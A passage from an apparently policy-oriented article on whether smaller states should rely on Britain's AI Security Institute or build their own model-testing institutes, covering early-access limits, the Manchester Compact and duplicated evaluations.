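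Canada is a close ally with its own institute and a seat in the international network. A smaller state should not expect better terms than Canada on its first attempt, and it has no Five Eyes channel for receiving the sensitive part.

On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, made a broader offer, telling a parliamentary committee that he was "opening up the capabilities and expertise of our AI Security Institute to other countries". In April Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, had said that many countries wanted to learn from the institute after its Mythos test, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The week before Burnham spoke, the governor of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey, had also called for more international cooperation on testing new models, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’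 of frontier AI* (2026).

The terms of the offer are almost entirely unknown. The release from 10 Downing Street does not specify which countries qualify, what they would pay, when the help would start or whether they would see unpublished results. It mentions £500 million from the Budget for testing frontier AI, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but no money for work with foreign governments. Separately, the institute is due to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami.

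Burnham's plan for a G20 agreement on AI safety, the Manchester Compact, is no clearer. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek article that relays Politico's reporting, says few people know what form it will take. It reports that private talks are expected first, with the aim of a deal in about a year. A smaller state that wants help with a purchase this winter should ask about the institute now rather than wait for the compact.

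A smaller state could ask the British institute for the full technical report on a named model, including the version and the number of attempts, and for permission to cite it when a supplier objects. It could also ask the institute to run the state's own questions or train two of its staff on Inspect. Training may be the easiest request to grant, because the tool is already public and no developer has to agree. An unpublished result on an American model would be harder to get. The developer may have shared the model on condition that the findings stay confidential, and after September the British government has reason to be careful with anything that might annoy Washington.

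Britain can't promise other countries early access to models, because the institute's own access depends on voluntary agreements. CEPA quotes Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up the institute, calling its partnership with the US government "very robust". If the reports about September are right, the institute can still have to wait its turn despite that partnership.

### The case against an institute in every country

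In an article for the think tank CEPA, Marta Granados Hernández warns that companies could face "a patchwork of overlapping evaluation regimes" if every government develops competing standards. The article lists Germany, Brazil, Israel and China among the countries that have set up institutes since the international network began with ten members in 2024. The problem is real, although Granados Hernández is a Google Public Policy Fellow at CEPA and Google would gain from having fewer testers to deal with.

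Early access is hard to extend to many institutes. Anthropic released Fable 5 in early June and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, about 12 weeks later. If the fourteen institutes in CEPA's count had each tested Fable 5 for a week in turn, the last would have finished after Fable 5.1 came out. They could all test at once, but then the company would have to answer fourteen teams' questions in the same busy weeks and trust every team not to leak an unreleased model. Most of these arrangements are voluntary, so a developer that loses patience can stop, and it would probably drop the institutes with the least to offer first.

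Conflicting standards cause harm when each government requires a model to pass its own tests before it can be sold. A company might accept that requirement from the EU, but it could decide that a country of six million people isn't worth a separate test and choose not to sell there. Citizens would then use the model through foreign accounts, without any local protection.

Neither problem applies to a unit that tests released products. It needs only a paid account from the developer, and it can publish its findings without the company's help. Its tests in Amharic or on the local tax code would not duplicate anyone's work. Where the subject is the same everywhere, a little duplication is worth paying for. For example, OpenAI's own tests and the British ones differed on how well Astra stays within its scope. A second or third good test of a model's help with weapons might reveal a similar difference,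 although a fourteenth would add very little.

Defenders of many institutes can also cite the events of September. One request from the White House can leave everyone else waiting if Britain is the only country outside the United States that sees new models early. This is a good reason to want several capable testers, but it doesn't show that each new institute would make the supply of tests more secure. The same request could have covered them all, and no foreign institute had a copy of Mythos 5.1 to test. Several institutes would have helped more if the problem had been in Britain, such as a budget cut or a government that wanted to suppress a result.

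Granados Hernández prefers relying on London, which she calls the best place for an independent appraisal for now. Bradley, whom she quotes, doubts that any single outside evaluator could set global standards. A country can use the British tests without accepting Britain's choice of what to test, if it has something of its own to contribute. Kenya got tasks about mobile-money fraud into an international test without any record of running a model itself. A smaller state that wants a place in early testing would do better to offer a foreign team good tasks that the team could not have written than to ask a developer for another copy of the model.
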